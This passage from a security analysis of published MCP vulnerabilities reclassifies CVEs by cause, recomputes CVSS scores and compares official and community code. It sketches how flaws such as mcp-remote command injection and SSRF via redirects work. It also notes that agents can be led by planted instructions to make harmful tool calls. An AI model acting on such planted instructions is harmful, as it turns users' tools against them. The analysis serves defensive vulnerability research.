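"Command injection" describes a flaw's cause, while "remote code execution" describes a result, in which the attacker can run code on someone else's machine. The Serverless flaw fits both labels because it is a command injection flaw that could lead to remote code execution. He et al. use the two as separate categories, so a record's category depends partly on whether the person labelling it noticed the cause or the result.

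Two flaws in Orval, a code generator, show how this happens. Orval reads an OpenAPI specification, a file describing a web API, and writes client code for it, including code for MCP. CVE Program's *orval MCP client is vulnerable to a code injection attack* (2026) covers CVE-2026-22785. Orval copied the specification's "summary" field into the generated code as a quoted string. A quotation mark in that field ended the string early, so the text after it became code.

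*Orval MCP client is vulnerable to code injection via unsanitized x-enum-descriptions* (CVE Program, 2026) covers CVE-2026-23947, published eight days after CVE-2026-22785. The CVE Program describes the flaw as "similar in nature" to the earlier one, but in a different field and a part of the program that the first fix had not touched. He et al. label CVE-2026-22785 command injection and CVE-2026-23947 remote code execution.

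Both flaws are better described as code injection than by either of the paper's labels, because the attacker's text becomes JavaScript or TypeScript. The titles of both records use that term, but GitHub, which assigned the identifiers, filed both under CWE-77, the entry for command injection. Counting by title, by CWE or by the paper's labels would therefore classify the pair in three different ways.

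He and colleagues label CVE-2026-23744, a flaw in the MCP server development tool MCPJam Inspector, as remote code execution caused by poor input validation. The CVE Program's *REC in MCPJam inspector due to HTTP Endpoint exposes* (2026) classifies the weakness as missing authentication (CWE-306). The tool listened for connections from other machines by default, and anyone who could reach it could make it install an MCP server of their choice. Better checks on the request's format would not have helped much, because the tool is meant to install servers. Moving this record to access control changes the root-cause counts to 17 for input validation and five for access control.

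This recount groups the 24 records by cause, leaving out the Linux driver and combining command and code injection. The combined group includes the seven command injections and the second Orval flaw. The remaining two "remote code execution" records, CVE-2025-68433 and CVE-2025-66562, also belong there, but less certainly. The paper tags both as input-validation failures and lists code injection as the main weakness type for that category as a whole.

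Grouped by cause, the 23 flaws consist of ten injection flaws, five path traversals, three cases of missing authentication or authorisation, two of DNS rebinding and three others. The published labels put 11 of 24 under command injection or remote code execution, so merging them by cause changes the share only slightly, from 46% to 43%.

Two more flaws could be reclassified under a stricter reading. The CVE Program (2026) describes CVE-2026-22688, in the document-analysis framework WeKnora, as command injection through the settings for local MCP servers. Any logged-in user could enter the command that starts such a server, and WeKnora would run it. But that field is meant to hold a command, so the mistake is arguably in who may edit it. He et al. describe the LibreChat flaw as "overly permissive command execution", which sounds much the same, but they label a similar problem in the workflow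 builder Flowise as unauthorised access.

Reclassifying the WeKnora and LibreChat flaws would leave eight injection flaws and raise missing authentication or authorisation to five, the same number as path traversal. Injection would still be the largest group, but its 35% share would be well below the majority it holds in the other two datasets.

### The same SSRF mistake in unrelated servers

SSRF hardly appears in the table, but it is the clearest example of unrelated teams making the same mistake. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, wrote in October that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had all fixed SSRF flaws in their MCP servers. Independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin reported all of these flaws. He had argued in May that the problem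 was structural, so teams with no code or owner in common would all produce it.

The shared mistake is that the server doesn't check where a request will end up. A simple check on the input isn't enough to prevent this. CVE Program's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026) covers CVE-2026-14540, a flaw in a Google server that connects AI applications to databases and other sources. The server cleaned the parameters it received but followed redirects without checking the address they led to, so an acceptable request could still reach an internal system.

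JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched content. According to Mohiuddin, one checked the domain against a list of allowed sites, but the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan's developers had evidently recognised the danger in the first tool. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched an address supplied by the caller, so the flaw did not come from the original.

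Others have found the same pattern elsewhere. *Otto Support*, a blog post by the security firm Bishop Fox, describes SSRF in mcp-atlassian, Microsoft's MarkItDown and a plugin for the agent OpenClaw. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) cites other people's public SSRF reports against a server in the MCP project's own repository and against Microsoft's Playwright server. Mohiuddin wrote this Internet-Draft, a working document for the internet's main standards body, under the surname Syed.

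As predicted, teams that share no code make this mistake independently. The five fixes don't show how often, because Mohiuddin was looking for SSRF and the number of servers he tested and found safe is unknown. The cases also don't show that the protocol causes the mistake, because any web service that fetches addresses for its users faces the same problem.

### An insecure default in the TypeScript SDK

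CVE-2025-66414 is an insecure default, not a case of untrusted text reaching a dangerous operation. The official TypeScript SDK included protection against DNS rebinding but left it off by default for servers that use HTTP. Version 1.24.0 fixed this.

According to NVD's *CVE-2025-66414 Detail*, an attack could work only if the developer had left the protection off and the server ran on the user's own machine, used one of the SDK's two HTTP transports, and required no authentication. Servers that communicate with the client through standard input and output were not affected. The entry adds that MCP's security guidance already advised against running local HTTP servers without authentication.

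CVE-2025-66414 is also hard to find by weakness type. He et al. list CWE-346, failure to validate a request's origin, as the main type for DNS rebinding. GitHub, as the CNA, filed the CVE under CWE-1188, an insecure default, and its advisory data (GitHub, 2025) adds CWE-350, which concerns trust in DNS lookups. A search for CWE-346 would therefore miss it.

Google's MCP Toolbox had two DNS rebinding flaws in 2026. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-9739* (2026), one arose because Google added settings to restrict which websites and hosts could connect but accidentally left in a fixed header that allowed every website. The flaw affected users of an older MCP transport.

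The other is CVE-2026-11624, which OSV (2026), an open vulnerability database, does file under CWE-346. Before version 0.25.0, users had no way to restrict the host. According to the description reproduced in Averlon's *CVE-2026-11624*, the new version added a setting for this but allowed every host by default, to avoid breaking existing installations. It prints a warning at startup instead. Google's fix left the Toolbox in roughly the state for which the TypeScript SDK received a CVE identifier, with protection off by default.

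He and colleagues tag both of their DNS rebinding records as protocol gaps, arguing that the initial specification left transport security requirements open. This argument is only partly convincing. The Toolbox description cites an MCP security warning that servers should validate the origin of incoming connections, so the guidance existed at least by then, and developers had not made this check the default. The remaining protocol-gap record, the slow pattern matching in CVE-2026-0621, looks more like an ordinary programming error in one SDK.

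### Why injection dominates

One explanation is that many MCP servers are thin wrappers that turn an existing command-line program, folder, database or web service into a tool, so nearly every argument ends up in a command, path, query or web request. He et al. argue that MCP's design encourages this by leading developers to expose powerful operations as callable tools. TrendAI goes further and writes that MCP "creates command injection risks by design".

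TrendAI's own data give this explanation some support. Command and code injection account for about 16% of the weakness types it lists across all AI software, but over 60% of those for MCP servers. Researchers look for injection in other AI software too, so their attention would have to be very uneven to produce a gap that large on its own. The comparison is rough, though, because half of TrendAI's AI dataset is graphics drivers and other hardware-related software, which tend to have memory errors instead.

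The class mix within MCP is harder to explain by design. Shi and colleagues sorted the 1,856 tools of 100 popular servers by their main function:

| Tool function | Share of tools | Matching flaw class | Share of 53 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal execution | 5.0% | Command injection | 50.9% |
| File access | 6.1% | Path traversal | 17.0% |
| Database access | 7.1% | SQL injection | 3.8% |
| Web access | 14.8% | SSRF | 5.7% |

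The flaws don't simply follow the tools' listed functions, or SSRF would be more common than command injection. Those functions come from the tools' descriptions, which may not mention that a tool runs a shell command internally, as with the Serverless "list-projects" tool. Most of the 53 flaws also come from servers outside the popular 100, or at least from a search that did not depend on popularity, so the two columns don't describe the same software.

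According to He and colleagues, client and SDK flaws tend to involve unauthorised access, hard-coded credentials, DNS rebinding and cross-site scripting. But eight of the 13 client and SDK records in their own list are command injection or remote code execution, compared with only three of the ten genuine server records. One of the eight, the Serverless flaw, is actually in a server, but moving it would not reverse the pattern. This suggests that wrapping commands as tools is not the whole explanation for injection flaws, since they would then be concentrated in servers.

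Alternatively, injection may dominate because people look for it. Command injection is easy to search for in source code, because a researcher or a program can find each call that runs a shell command and check whether a tool argument can reach it. SSRF through a redirect is harder to see, because the code may check the original address correctly. Finding one flaw also prompts people to look for others like it. Orval's second record followed its first within days, and GitLab's *Orval has Code Injection via unsanitized x-enum-descriptions using JS comments* describes a further advisory, issued because the second fix was also incomplete.

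Surveys that look for other flaws find many of them. The security vendor CloudSEK cites an analysis by BlueRock Security that found 36.7% of more than 7,000 servers vulnerable to SSRF. SSRF accounts for three of Shi and colleagues' 53 flaws and none of He and colleagues' 24. Adversa AI, another vendor, summarises a test of live servers in which 91.8% had no authentication. Whoever installed a company's server may have chosen to run it without authentication, so a CNA often has no product flaw to record.

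Design probably explains why untrusted text reaches sensitive operations so often in MCP software. Taint-style flaws are still the majority after the recount, at 15 of 23 in He and colleagues' corrected list, compared with 43 of 53 in the Shi dataset. Command injection's lead over SSRF is much less certain, and could shrink as more people test servers by sending them requests, as Mohiuddin's scanner does. His draft reports results only from purpose-built test servers, but the live-server test that Adversa AI summarises checked 414 servers for ten classes of flaw and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities. The summary's examples are SQL injection, SSRF, prompt template injection and path traversal.

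## How severe the recorded flaws are

Published severity figures for MCP flaws differ almost as much as the counts do. He et al. rate 87.5% of their 24 records High or Critical, while TrendAI's figure for MCP servers is 38.2%. Both use CVSS scores, which combine several judgements about a flaw into one number. Scores from 9.0 up are Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 High, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium and 0.1 to 3.9 Low. Much of the gap depends on which flaws had a score and who assigned it.

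### Scoring CVE-2025-6514

CVE-2025-6514 is a command injection flaw in mcp-remote, the program that connects clients to remote servers. When a remote server requires a login, it sends mcp-remote the address of a login page, and mcp-remote opens that address on the user's computer. A malicious server can send something else. According to SC Media, researchers at the software-security company JFrog sent the file path of Windows Calculator, and Calculator opened. They then found that they could run any command on Windows by hiding a PowerShell expression in the address.

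MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025) lists the scorer's choices for the flaw in a short code called a CVSS 3.1 vector. Each choice has a fixed weight:

| Metric | Choice | Meaning here | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network | The attacker can be anywhere on the internet | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low | The attack needs no special conditions | 0.77 |
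| Privileges required (PR) | None | The attacker needs no account on the target | 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | Required | The victim has to connect to the malicious server | 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Changed | The harm extends beyond the component with the flaw | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability (C, I, A) | High for each | The attacker can read, alter or block everything | 0.56 each |

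The first step combines the three kinds of harm:

1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 0.9148

With Scope changed, the formula converts this into an impact score as follows:

7.52 × (0.9148 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.9148 − 0.02)^15 = 6.048

The exploitability score is the product of the first four weights and a constant:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835

The base score is the sum of the two, multiplied by 1.08 because Scope is changed, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place:

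1.08 × (6.048 + 2.835) = 9.594, which rounds up to 9.6

If the scorer had chosen "unchanged" for Scope, the impact score would be 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.873, and the 1.08 multiplier would not apply. The impact and exploitability scores would add up to 8.708, which rounds up to 8.8, making the flaw High instead of Critical.

The choice is debatable, and the record doesn't explain it. Scope is changed when a flaw in one component lets an attacker harm something that a different security authority controls, as when code escapes from a sandbox. A scorer could argue that this applies because mcp-remote is only supposed to pass messages and the attack takes over the whole user account. But "unchanged" would be just as easy to defend, because mcp-remote normally runs with the user's permissions and nothing separates it from the rest of the account.

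JFrog made that choice and, as the CNA, also assigned the identifier. JFrog's advisory of the same title (2025) credits the discovery to Or Peles, one of its researchers. Nobody has added a second CVSS score. The flaw is serious under either reading of Scope, but the 9.6 fits Windows best. SC Media reports that on macOS and Linux an attacker can start programs but has only limited control over their parameters.

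### The published distributions

*Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline for software in general. It compares security fixes made with AI coding agents to 13,199 other advisories that GitHub had reviewed.

| Records | Number | Critical | High | High or Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, MCP | 24 | 58.3% | 29.2% | 87.5% |
| Girnus and colleagues (TrendAI), MCP servers | 102 | Not given | Not given | 38.2% |
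| Girnus and colleagues, all AI software, scored records only | 3,257 | 11.1% | 37.9% | 48.9% |
| Girnus and colleagues, all AI software, every record | 6,086 | 5.9% | 20.3% | 26.2% |
| Segal and colleagues, GitHub advisories | 13,199 | 10.9% | 39.4% | 50.3% |

The Critical share in He and colleagues' records is more than five times the baseline. If their 24 records were a random draw from advisories like those in the baseline, the chance of 21 or more being High or Critical would be less than 1 in 6,000, so the small sample alone doesn't explain the gap. Their suggested explanation is that MCP servers often have privileged access to files, databases and APIs, which makes an ordinary mistake more harmful. That is plausible, but the records are not a random draw, and some of the severity labels are questionable.

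TrendAI's 38.2% probably includes unscored records in the denominator, which may be why it looks like the opposite result. The figure matches 39 of the 102 MCP records, but that is weak evidence, since 21 of 55 would also give 38.2%. A better check is to average the report's eight category shares, weighted by category size. This gives about 30%, which is close to the 26.2% of all AI-related records that Girnus and colleagues count as High or Critical, and far from the 48.9% of scored ones. At one point, the report mistakenly describes the 26.2% as a share of scored records.

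Across all AI software, 53.5% of TrendAI's records had a score. If the same share of the 102 MCP server records had one, about 55 were scored, and the 39 would make up 71% of them. This rough estimate would put MCP servers well above the GitHub baseline instead of below it, and the two MCP datasets would differ by about 16 percentage points rather than 49.

TrendAI's report also counts only CVSS version 3 scores, so records with only a version 4.0 score appear as unscored in its figures. Such records are common, making up 26.5% of Segal and colleagues' baseline advisories.

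How researchers find flaws also affects recorded severity. TrendAI's bug-bounty programme received 35 reports of flaws in AI software, and 23% of them were Critical, about twice the share among scored AI records in general. Bug hunters have good reason to look for and report serious flaws. He et al. removed incomplete records, which may also have filtered out some minor flaws.

The baseline is also an imperfect match. Segal and colleagues weighted it towards the months when AI-assisted fixes appeared, mostly in 2026, whereas 17 of He and colleagues' 24 identifiers are from 2025. It also includes only advisories that GitHub's staff had reviewed, which leaves out many obscure projects. Still, its 50.3% is close to the 48.9% that TrendAI found among scored AI records, so about half is a reasonable expectation for a set of scored flaws.

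### Three flaws in mcp-server-git

He and colleagues don't print a severity for each of their 24 records, so a reader can check only the ones they discuss in the text. They call all three flaws in Anthropic's mcp-server-git Critical. Neither GitHub, which assigned the identifiers, nor the NVD agrees:

| Record | Flaw | He and colleagues | GitHub, CVSS 4.0 | NVD, CVSS 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143 | The git_init tool could create a repository in any folder the server could access | Critical | 6.5 Medium | 8.8 High |
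| CVE-2025-68144 | The git_diff and git_checkout tools accepted command-line options as arguments | Critical | 6.3 Medium | 7.1 High |
| CVE-2025-68145 | The server did not enforce its restriction to one repository | Critical | 6.4 Medium | 9.1 Critical |

The scores for the first and third flaws come from copies of the records at GCVE (2025), a European vulnerability database. For CVE-2025-68144, GCVE has an early copy with only GitHub's score of 6.3. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), a page from Croatia's national incident-response team, has the later score of 7.1, which AKAOMA's *CVE-2025-68144 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2025) attributes to NVD.

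The reference list in He et al. contradicts the paper's severity labels. It gives CVE-2025-68144 a CVSS version 3 score of 8.1 and CVE-2025-68145 a score of 7.1, both High. The list also seems to swap the two flaws' scores, because the figures beside CVE-2025-68145 (7.1 and 6.3) are the published scores for CVE-2025-68144.

Their description of CVE-2025-68144 is also more alarming than the official one. In their example, the attacker adds a shell command to an argument and the server runs it. The CVE record describes a narrower flaw, in which Git treats the argument as an option such as "--output" and the attacker can overwrite files. NVD's score matches the record, with high impact on integrity, low impact on availability and none on confidentiality. If an attacker could run any command, all three would be High and the score would be 8.8, which is still below Critical.

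GitHub's and NVD's scores differ partly because they used different versions of CVSS. GitHub used version 4.0, which has no Scope metric. Scorers instead rate harm to the vulnerable system and to other systems separately, and the latter affects the score less. For all three flaws, GitHub's analysts recorded harm only to other systems, not to the server itself. NVD's analysts, using version 3.1, treated the same harm as falling within the vulnerable component and rated Scope as Unchanged.

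GitHub's view is that the harm from CVE-2025-68143 falls on other systems. In version 3.1, that view would set Scope to Changed, making the vector identical to the one for mcp-remote. The flaw would then score 9.6, a Critical rating, whereas the same view produces a Medium rating in the other version.

NVD's ratings are not entirely consistent with each other either. Its analysts decided that attacks on CVE-2025-68143 and CVE-2025-68144 require user interaction but, according to GCVE, that attacks on CVE-2025-68145 do not. Yet an attacker reaches all three flaws through a tool call to the same server, and GitHub's analysts chose "passive" user interaction for all three. With user interaction required, CVE-2025-68145 would score 8.1 instead of 9.1, and none of the three would be Critical. He and colleagues' reference list also gives a score of 8.1, but lists it beside the wrong flaw.

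CISA also rates flaws through Vulnrichment, using a decision scheme rather than a score. It rates the technical impact of CVE-2025-68143 and CVE-2025-68145 as "partial", although NVD gives CVE-2025-68143 the maximum rating for harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. CISA rates the technical impact of the mcp-remote flaw as "total".

These disagreements matter in a dataset of only 24 flaws. With NVD's scores, two of the three flaws move from Critical to High, so the Critical share falls from 58% to 50%, while the combined Critical and High share stays at 87.5%. With GitHub's scores, all three become Medium and the combined share falls to 75%. A random draw from the baseline would reach 75% about once in 80 tries, and the published 87.5% less than once in 6,000. Removing the unrelated Linux sound driver flaw has less effect, changing the published combined share to 87% or 91%,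 depending on that flaw's rating in the dataset.

At least one other record in the set changes severity band depending on the CVSS version. OSV's *GHSA-p6rm-483j-37jf* (2025) covers CVE-2025-9262, a command injection in the client mcp-cli, and lists it as 5.6 (Medium) under version 3.1 and 2.9 (Low) under version 4.0. Part of the gap comes from an optional adjustment in the 4.0 score for flaws that have only a proof-of-concept exploit. A severity average that mixes the two versions or ignores such adjustments combines scores that aren't comparable.

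### Fewer scores from the NVD

For years, the NVD added its own assessment to most CVE records. NIST says the programme once aimed to analyse every CVE but now uses a "risk-based model" because the number of records has grown so much.

The new criteria took effect on 15 April 2026. As The Hacker News (2026) sets out, NVD gives priority to three groups:

- flaws in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited
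- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in "critical software" as a US executive order defines it, which includes programs that run with elevated privileges or control access to data

NVD marks everything else "Not Scheduled". Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, as saying "our backlog keeps increasing too". The March 2026 cut-off affects both MCP datasets, because all of He and colleagues' records and all 95 MCP server records that TrendAI counts for 2025 are older than that. NVD may never score those it had not yet analysed.

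According to MeriTalk (2026), NVD enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, an all-time high, but submissions had risen by 263% since 2020. If the CVE list grows by about 112,000 records in 2026, the same output would cover a little over a third of them.

CVE-2025-6514 seems to be among the records left without an NVD score under the new criteria. Arawa's copy of the mcp-remote record (2025) shows its NVD status as "Deferred" and its last modification as 15 April 2026, the day the criteria took effect. Because the status is "Deferred" rather than "Not Scheduled", the connection is likely but not certain. In GCVE's copy from November, the status was still "Deferred" and JFrog's 9.6 was still the only score. NVD scored mcp-server-git's CVE-2025-68144 sooner, giving it a 7.1 by 14 April, the day before the change.

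NVD put aside the mcp-remote flaw despite its high EPSS score, an estimate of the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. GCVE listed the score as 77% on 5 November 2026, higher than 99.5% of all scored flaws. The two mcp-server-git flaws for which GCVE gives a figure were at 7% and 8% in October, and Segal and colleagues found a median of 0.34% among their baseline advisories. But NVD's first criterion covers only known exploitation, and CISA had recorded none for mcp-remote when it assessed the flaw in July 2025.

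NIST accepts that its criteria will miss some serious flaws. ITPro reports that anyone can ask NVD by email to analyse a particular record, which it will do "as resources allow". A maintainer or large user of an MCP server could ask, but a small community server may have nobody with a reason to do so.

Fewer NVD scores will probably affect MCP records in two ways. If the CNA supplies no score, the record may stay unscored, since CISA's additions to the mcp-remote and mcp-server-git records contain no CVSS score. If the CNA scores only in version 4.0, as GitHub did for mcp-server-git, a count based on version 3 scores will omit the record. A reader who looks up the mcp-server-git records would see three Medium flaws, with no sign that another scorer might rate one of them Critical. Later severity figures for MCP will depend more on whether and how individual CNAs score flaws, and the drop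 in NVD scores alone could change the High or Critical share from 2025 to 2026.

### What CVSS leaves out for agent tools

CVSS predates AI agents, and some of its metrics are hard to apply to a flaw that an attacker reaches through a language model. The base score also describes a flaw in general, while the severity of a flaw in an MCP server can depend more on the particular installation than on the flaw itself.

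The clearest omission from the base score is how much access the user has granted the server. The "privileges required" metric covers what the attacker needs before the attack, not what the server can do. CVE-2025-68143 affects any folder that the server process can access, and its base score is the same however much that includes. It may be a few source files if the server runs in a container with a single project, or it may include login keys and private documents if the server runs under an ordinary account.

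User interaction is just as hard to score. In CVSS 3.1, this metric records whether a human other than the attacker has to take part. Some clients require the user to approve every tool call, and an approval click is clearly an interaction. Others let the model act alone for hours. If the model makes the call by itself after reading a planted instruction, the only human involvement may be the original request, which could have been an innocent request to summarise a document.

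CVSS also has no metric for whether a model can be led to make the call. The closest is attack complexity, which is "High" when success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. A model that follows planted instructions only some of the time arguably fits that description. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, 57% of attack prompts worked on GPT-4o, and the rate could be very different for another model or system prompt. NVD rated attack complexity "Low" for all three mcp-server-git flaws.

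Applying the version 3.1 formula to CVE-2025-68143 shows how much these circumstances could matter:

| Situation | Change to NVD's vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As NVD scored it | None | 8.8 High |
| The agent calls tools without asking anyone | User interaction: none | 9.8 Critical |
| The model follows the planted instruction only sometimes | Attack complexity: high | 7.5 High |
| The server can reach only one unimportant folder | All three harms: low | 6.3 Medium |

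CVSS lets organisations make some of these changes through its environmental metrics, which replace the published values with ones that fit their own installation. In GitHub's vectors for mcp-server-git, these metrics are all "not defined", which is normal because a CNA cannot know how each user has set up the software. A developer who installs a free server on a laptop is unlikely to make the adjustment.

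Severity scores can also miss the effect of combining flaws, since each CVE record normally has a score for one flaw alone. An agent often has several tools from several servers, and an attacker can use one tool to make an attack through another possible. The record for CVE-2025-68143 suggests how this could happen within a single server. Once git_init had turned a folder into a repository, the server's other Git tools could work on it too. None of the three mcp-server-git scores measures what an attacker could do with all three flaws together.

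OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has been developing a supplement to CVSS called the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which combines a CVSS score with ratings for features of the agent, such as its autonomy and tool access. AIVSS addresses the right problem, but the CVE records for mcp-remote and mcp-server-git contain no AIVSS score, and a CNA would have trouble supplying one. The same server can run under an assistant that asks for approval before every call or under an agent that never asks, so a rating that includes autonomy would have to be assigned to each installation.

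## Which code the flaws are in: clients, servers, SDKs, official and community

Of their 24 records, He and colleagues place 11 in servers, eight in clients and five in SDKs, and they conclude that servers have more flaws than clients. But several of the labels are wrong. Leaving out the Linux sound driver, which they count as a server, and assigning every other record to the software it describes gives nine flaws each for servers and clients.

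### Checking the component labels

Only three of the five SDK records concern SDKs. Of the other two, one is CVE-2026-22688 in WeKnora, a document-analysis application that the CVE Program lists under Tencent. WeKnora starts MCP servers from settings that its users enter, which makes it a client. The other, CVE-2025-69256, is in the Serverless Framework's experimental built-in MCP server. According to *CVE-2025-69256* (2025), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, less than 0.1% of the framework's users use that server.

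The SDK label does fit Arcade MCP (CVE-2025-66454), which releasealert.dev's *CVE-2025-66454* describes as a server framework and tool library. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-66454*, Arcade MCP's HTTP server started with the default secret "dev" and never checked or replaced it. Anyone who knew the secret could forge login tokens and call the server's tools. The other two SDK records are in the official TypeScript SDK.

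Two of the server labels are also doubtful. Flowise is an application for building AI workflows. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8943* (2025) describes a Flowise feature that runs operating-system commands to start local MCP servers. MCPJam Inspector (CVE-2026-23744) is a tool for testing servers, so it connects to them as a client does.

The two Orval records don't fit any of the three labels well, because Orval generates code. He et al. call both client flaws, and the title of CVE-2026-22785 mentions an "MCP client". But OSV's *CVE-2026-22785* (2026) locates the bug in the logic that generates MCP servers. The later flaw has an even weaker link to the protocol. MITRE's *CVE-2026-23947* places it in Orval's core package, in a function that writes out lists of permitted values. A strict count could drop that record and leave 22.

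| Component | He and colleagues' labels | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 11 | 9 |
| Clients, including host applications | 8 | 9 |
| SDKs | 5 | 3 |
| Code generators | No such label | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 23 |

With the corrected labels, injection is still more common in clients than in servers. Six of the nine client records have the paper's labels for command injection or remote code execution, compared with three of the nine server records. Most of the difference comes from how clients start local servers, which is also the subject of the STDIO dispute.

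### Sorting the records by publisher

None of the four main studies separates official from community code, but the 24 identifiers make it possible. In the table below, "MCP project" means software the project itself publishes. "Vendor" means a server a company publishes to connect its own product to AI applications. Everything else is community code.

| CVE | Software | Component | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
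| CVE-2025-68143, CVE-2025-68144, CVE-2025-68145 | mcp-server-git | Server | MCP project |
| CVE-2025-66414, CVE-2026-0621 | TypeScript SDK | SDK | MCP project |
| CVE-2025-9611 | Microsoft's Playwright server | Server | Vendor |
| CVE-2025-69256 | Serverless Framework's server | Server | Vendor |
| CVE-2025-9654 | mcp-ssh | Server | Community |
| CVE-2025-67366 | filesystem-mcp | Server | Community |
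| CVE-2025-67364 | fast-filesystem-mcp | Server | Community |
| CVE-2025-66689 | Zen MCP Server | Server | Community |
| CVE-2025-9262 | mcp-cli | Client | Community |
| CVE-2025-66562 | TUUI | Client | Community |
| CVE-2025-66580, CVE-2026-23523 | Dive | Client | Community |
| CVE-2026-22252 | LibreChat | Client | Community |
| CVE-2026-23744 | MCPJam Inspector | Client | Community |
| CVE-2025-68433 | Zed | Client | Community (company product) |
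| CVE-2025-8943 | Flowise | Client | Community (company product) |
| CVE-2026-22688 | WeKnora | Client | Community (company product) |
| CVE-2025-66454 | Arcade MCP | SDK | Community (company product) |
| CVE-2026-22785, CVE-2026-23947 | Orval | Code generator | Community |

Of the 23 records, five (22%) concern the MCP project's code, two (9%) vendor code and 16 (70%) community code. The community group ranges from one-person servers to an application from Tencent. Moving its four company products to the vendor group would give vendors six records and leave community code with 12.

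The project accounts for 22% of the records but 11% of the 18 affected products. Its five records come from two pieces of software, while the 16 community records come from 14.

The mistakes don't differ much between the groups. NVD's *CVE-2025-67366* and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-67364* (2026) describe nearly the same bug in two community file servers. Each server checked whether a path was inside the permitted folder without first resolving symbolic links (entries that point to another location), so a link inside the folder could lead out of it. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-66689*, Zen MCP Server blocked only paths that exactly matched its list of forbidden system folders, so subfolders of those folders passed the check. The official mcp-server-git also failed to enforce a folder boundary properly, in CVE-2025-68145.

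### Repeating the count on other lists

TrendAI and Wallarm don't list the records behind their larger totals, so nobody outside can sort those by publisher. It is possible to extend the list of 24, though. At least seven MCP records from the same period are missing from it:

- two in the project's own code, the MCP Inspector and the Python SDK
- five in other software: mcp-remote, Markdownify, xcode-mcp-server, MCP Gateway and Vet

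Adding these to the 23 gives 30 records, seven of them (23%) for flaws in the project's code. The share barely changes, which is mildly reassuring, but the added records are the better-known omissions, not a random sample.

The section of *mcp-security-workshop* on DNS rebinding and other network attacks gives a very different result. Of its nine flaws, three are in the project's own code (the two SDKs and the Inspector), four are in software from Microsoft, Neo4j, Grafana and Coder, and two are in MCP Gateway and Vet. The catalogue gives CVE identifiers for only six of the nine, including all three of the project's flaws but only one of the four in those companies' software. Counting only flaws with CVEs therefore raises the project's share from a third to a half. Nine flaws of one general type can't represent the whole ecosystem, but they show how a count of CVEs can make the project's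 share look larger than it is.

Microsoft's Playwright server almost certainly had one DNS rebinding flaw, recorded under two CVE identifiers. The catalogue's CVE-2025-53034 and the CVE-2025-9611 described in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9611* (2026) both concern a missing check on the origin of a request in versions before 0.0.40. This favours the lower overlap estimate for 2025, 48 records.

### Why a share of records is not a rate of flaws

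The project's 22% share doesn't show whether its code is safer than community code. That comparison requires a rate, such as flaws per server or per installation, and which group looks safer can depend on the rate used.

If we assume that the MCP project publishes ten servers, its three server records would be a rate of three per ten servers. The list has four records for community servers, and the Zero Day Initiative's scan covered 19,000 servers, most of them presumably community code. That would be about one record per 4,750 servers, which would make the official rate about 1,400 times higher.

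Counting records per download gives the opposite result. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, a disclosure by a company that sells software-security tools, reports more than 150 million downloads of affected MCP software. If all of those were downloads of the official SDKs, the list's two records for the TypeScript SDK would be one per 75 million downloads. The community tool mcp-remote had one record for roughly 437,000 downloads, a rate about 170 times higher. These rates are weak evidence, because OX does not break its total down by package and a download may be an automated build that nobody runs.

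Server counts are no firmer:

| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| *Exposed by Design* | Internet-facing servers, confirmed | 640 |
| *Exposed by Design* | Servers fully tested | 414 |
| OX Security | Publicly accessible servers | Over 7,000 |
| OX Security | Vulnerable instances | Up to 200,000 |

*Exposed by Design* (2026), the live-server study that Adversa AI summarises, comes closest to a real rate because its researchers knew how many servers they had tested. They found 68 vulnerabilities, all with GitHub advisory identifiers, or about 16 for every 100 servers tested. The share of vulnerable servers could be lower, since one server can have several flaws. To compare official with community code, a study like this would have to sort its servers by publisher and report the results separately. The 68 advisories from *Exposed by Design* are almost three times as many as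 He and colleagues' records, so one team's choice of what to test could greatly change the published totals.

The MCP registry does not keep versions of the tool definitions that clients depend on, according to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of unannounced changes to MCP servers. A server can therefore change what its tools do while keeping its name, so an earlier census or test result may no longer describe it.

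Researchers also scrutinize official code more, because a bug in an SDK or a reference server affects many people. A server with a dozen users may never be investigated at all. The three mcp-server-git identifiers are consecutive, which suggests that they came from a single investigation.

Someone who finds a flaw in a small project may struggle to report it. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-9262*, the maintainer of mcp-cli, a community command-line client, did not respond when contacted about its command injection flaw. That flaw still got a CVE record, but others will have gone unpublished after a maintainer didn't reply. The official projects are better equipped to receive reports and publish advisories, so a larger share of their known flaws probably becomes public.

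These differences tend to raise official projects' share of the records. CVE counting lowers it, because one SDK record covers every server built with the vulnerable version. So a project with 22% of the records could account for much more than 22% of the exposed installations, even if its code has fewer flaws per line.

### How MCP starts a local server

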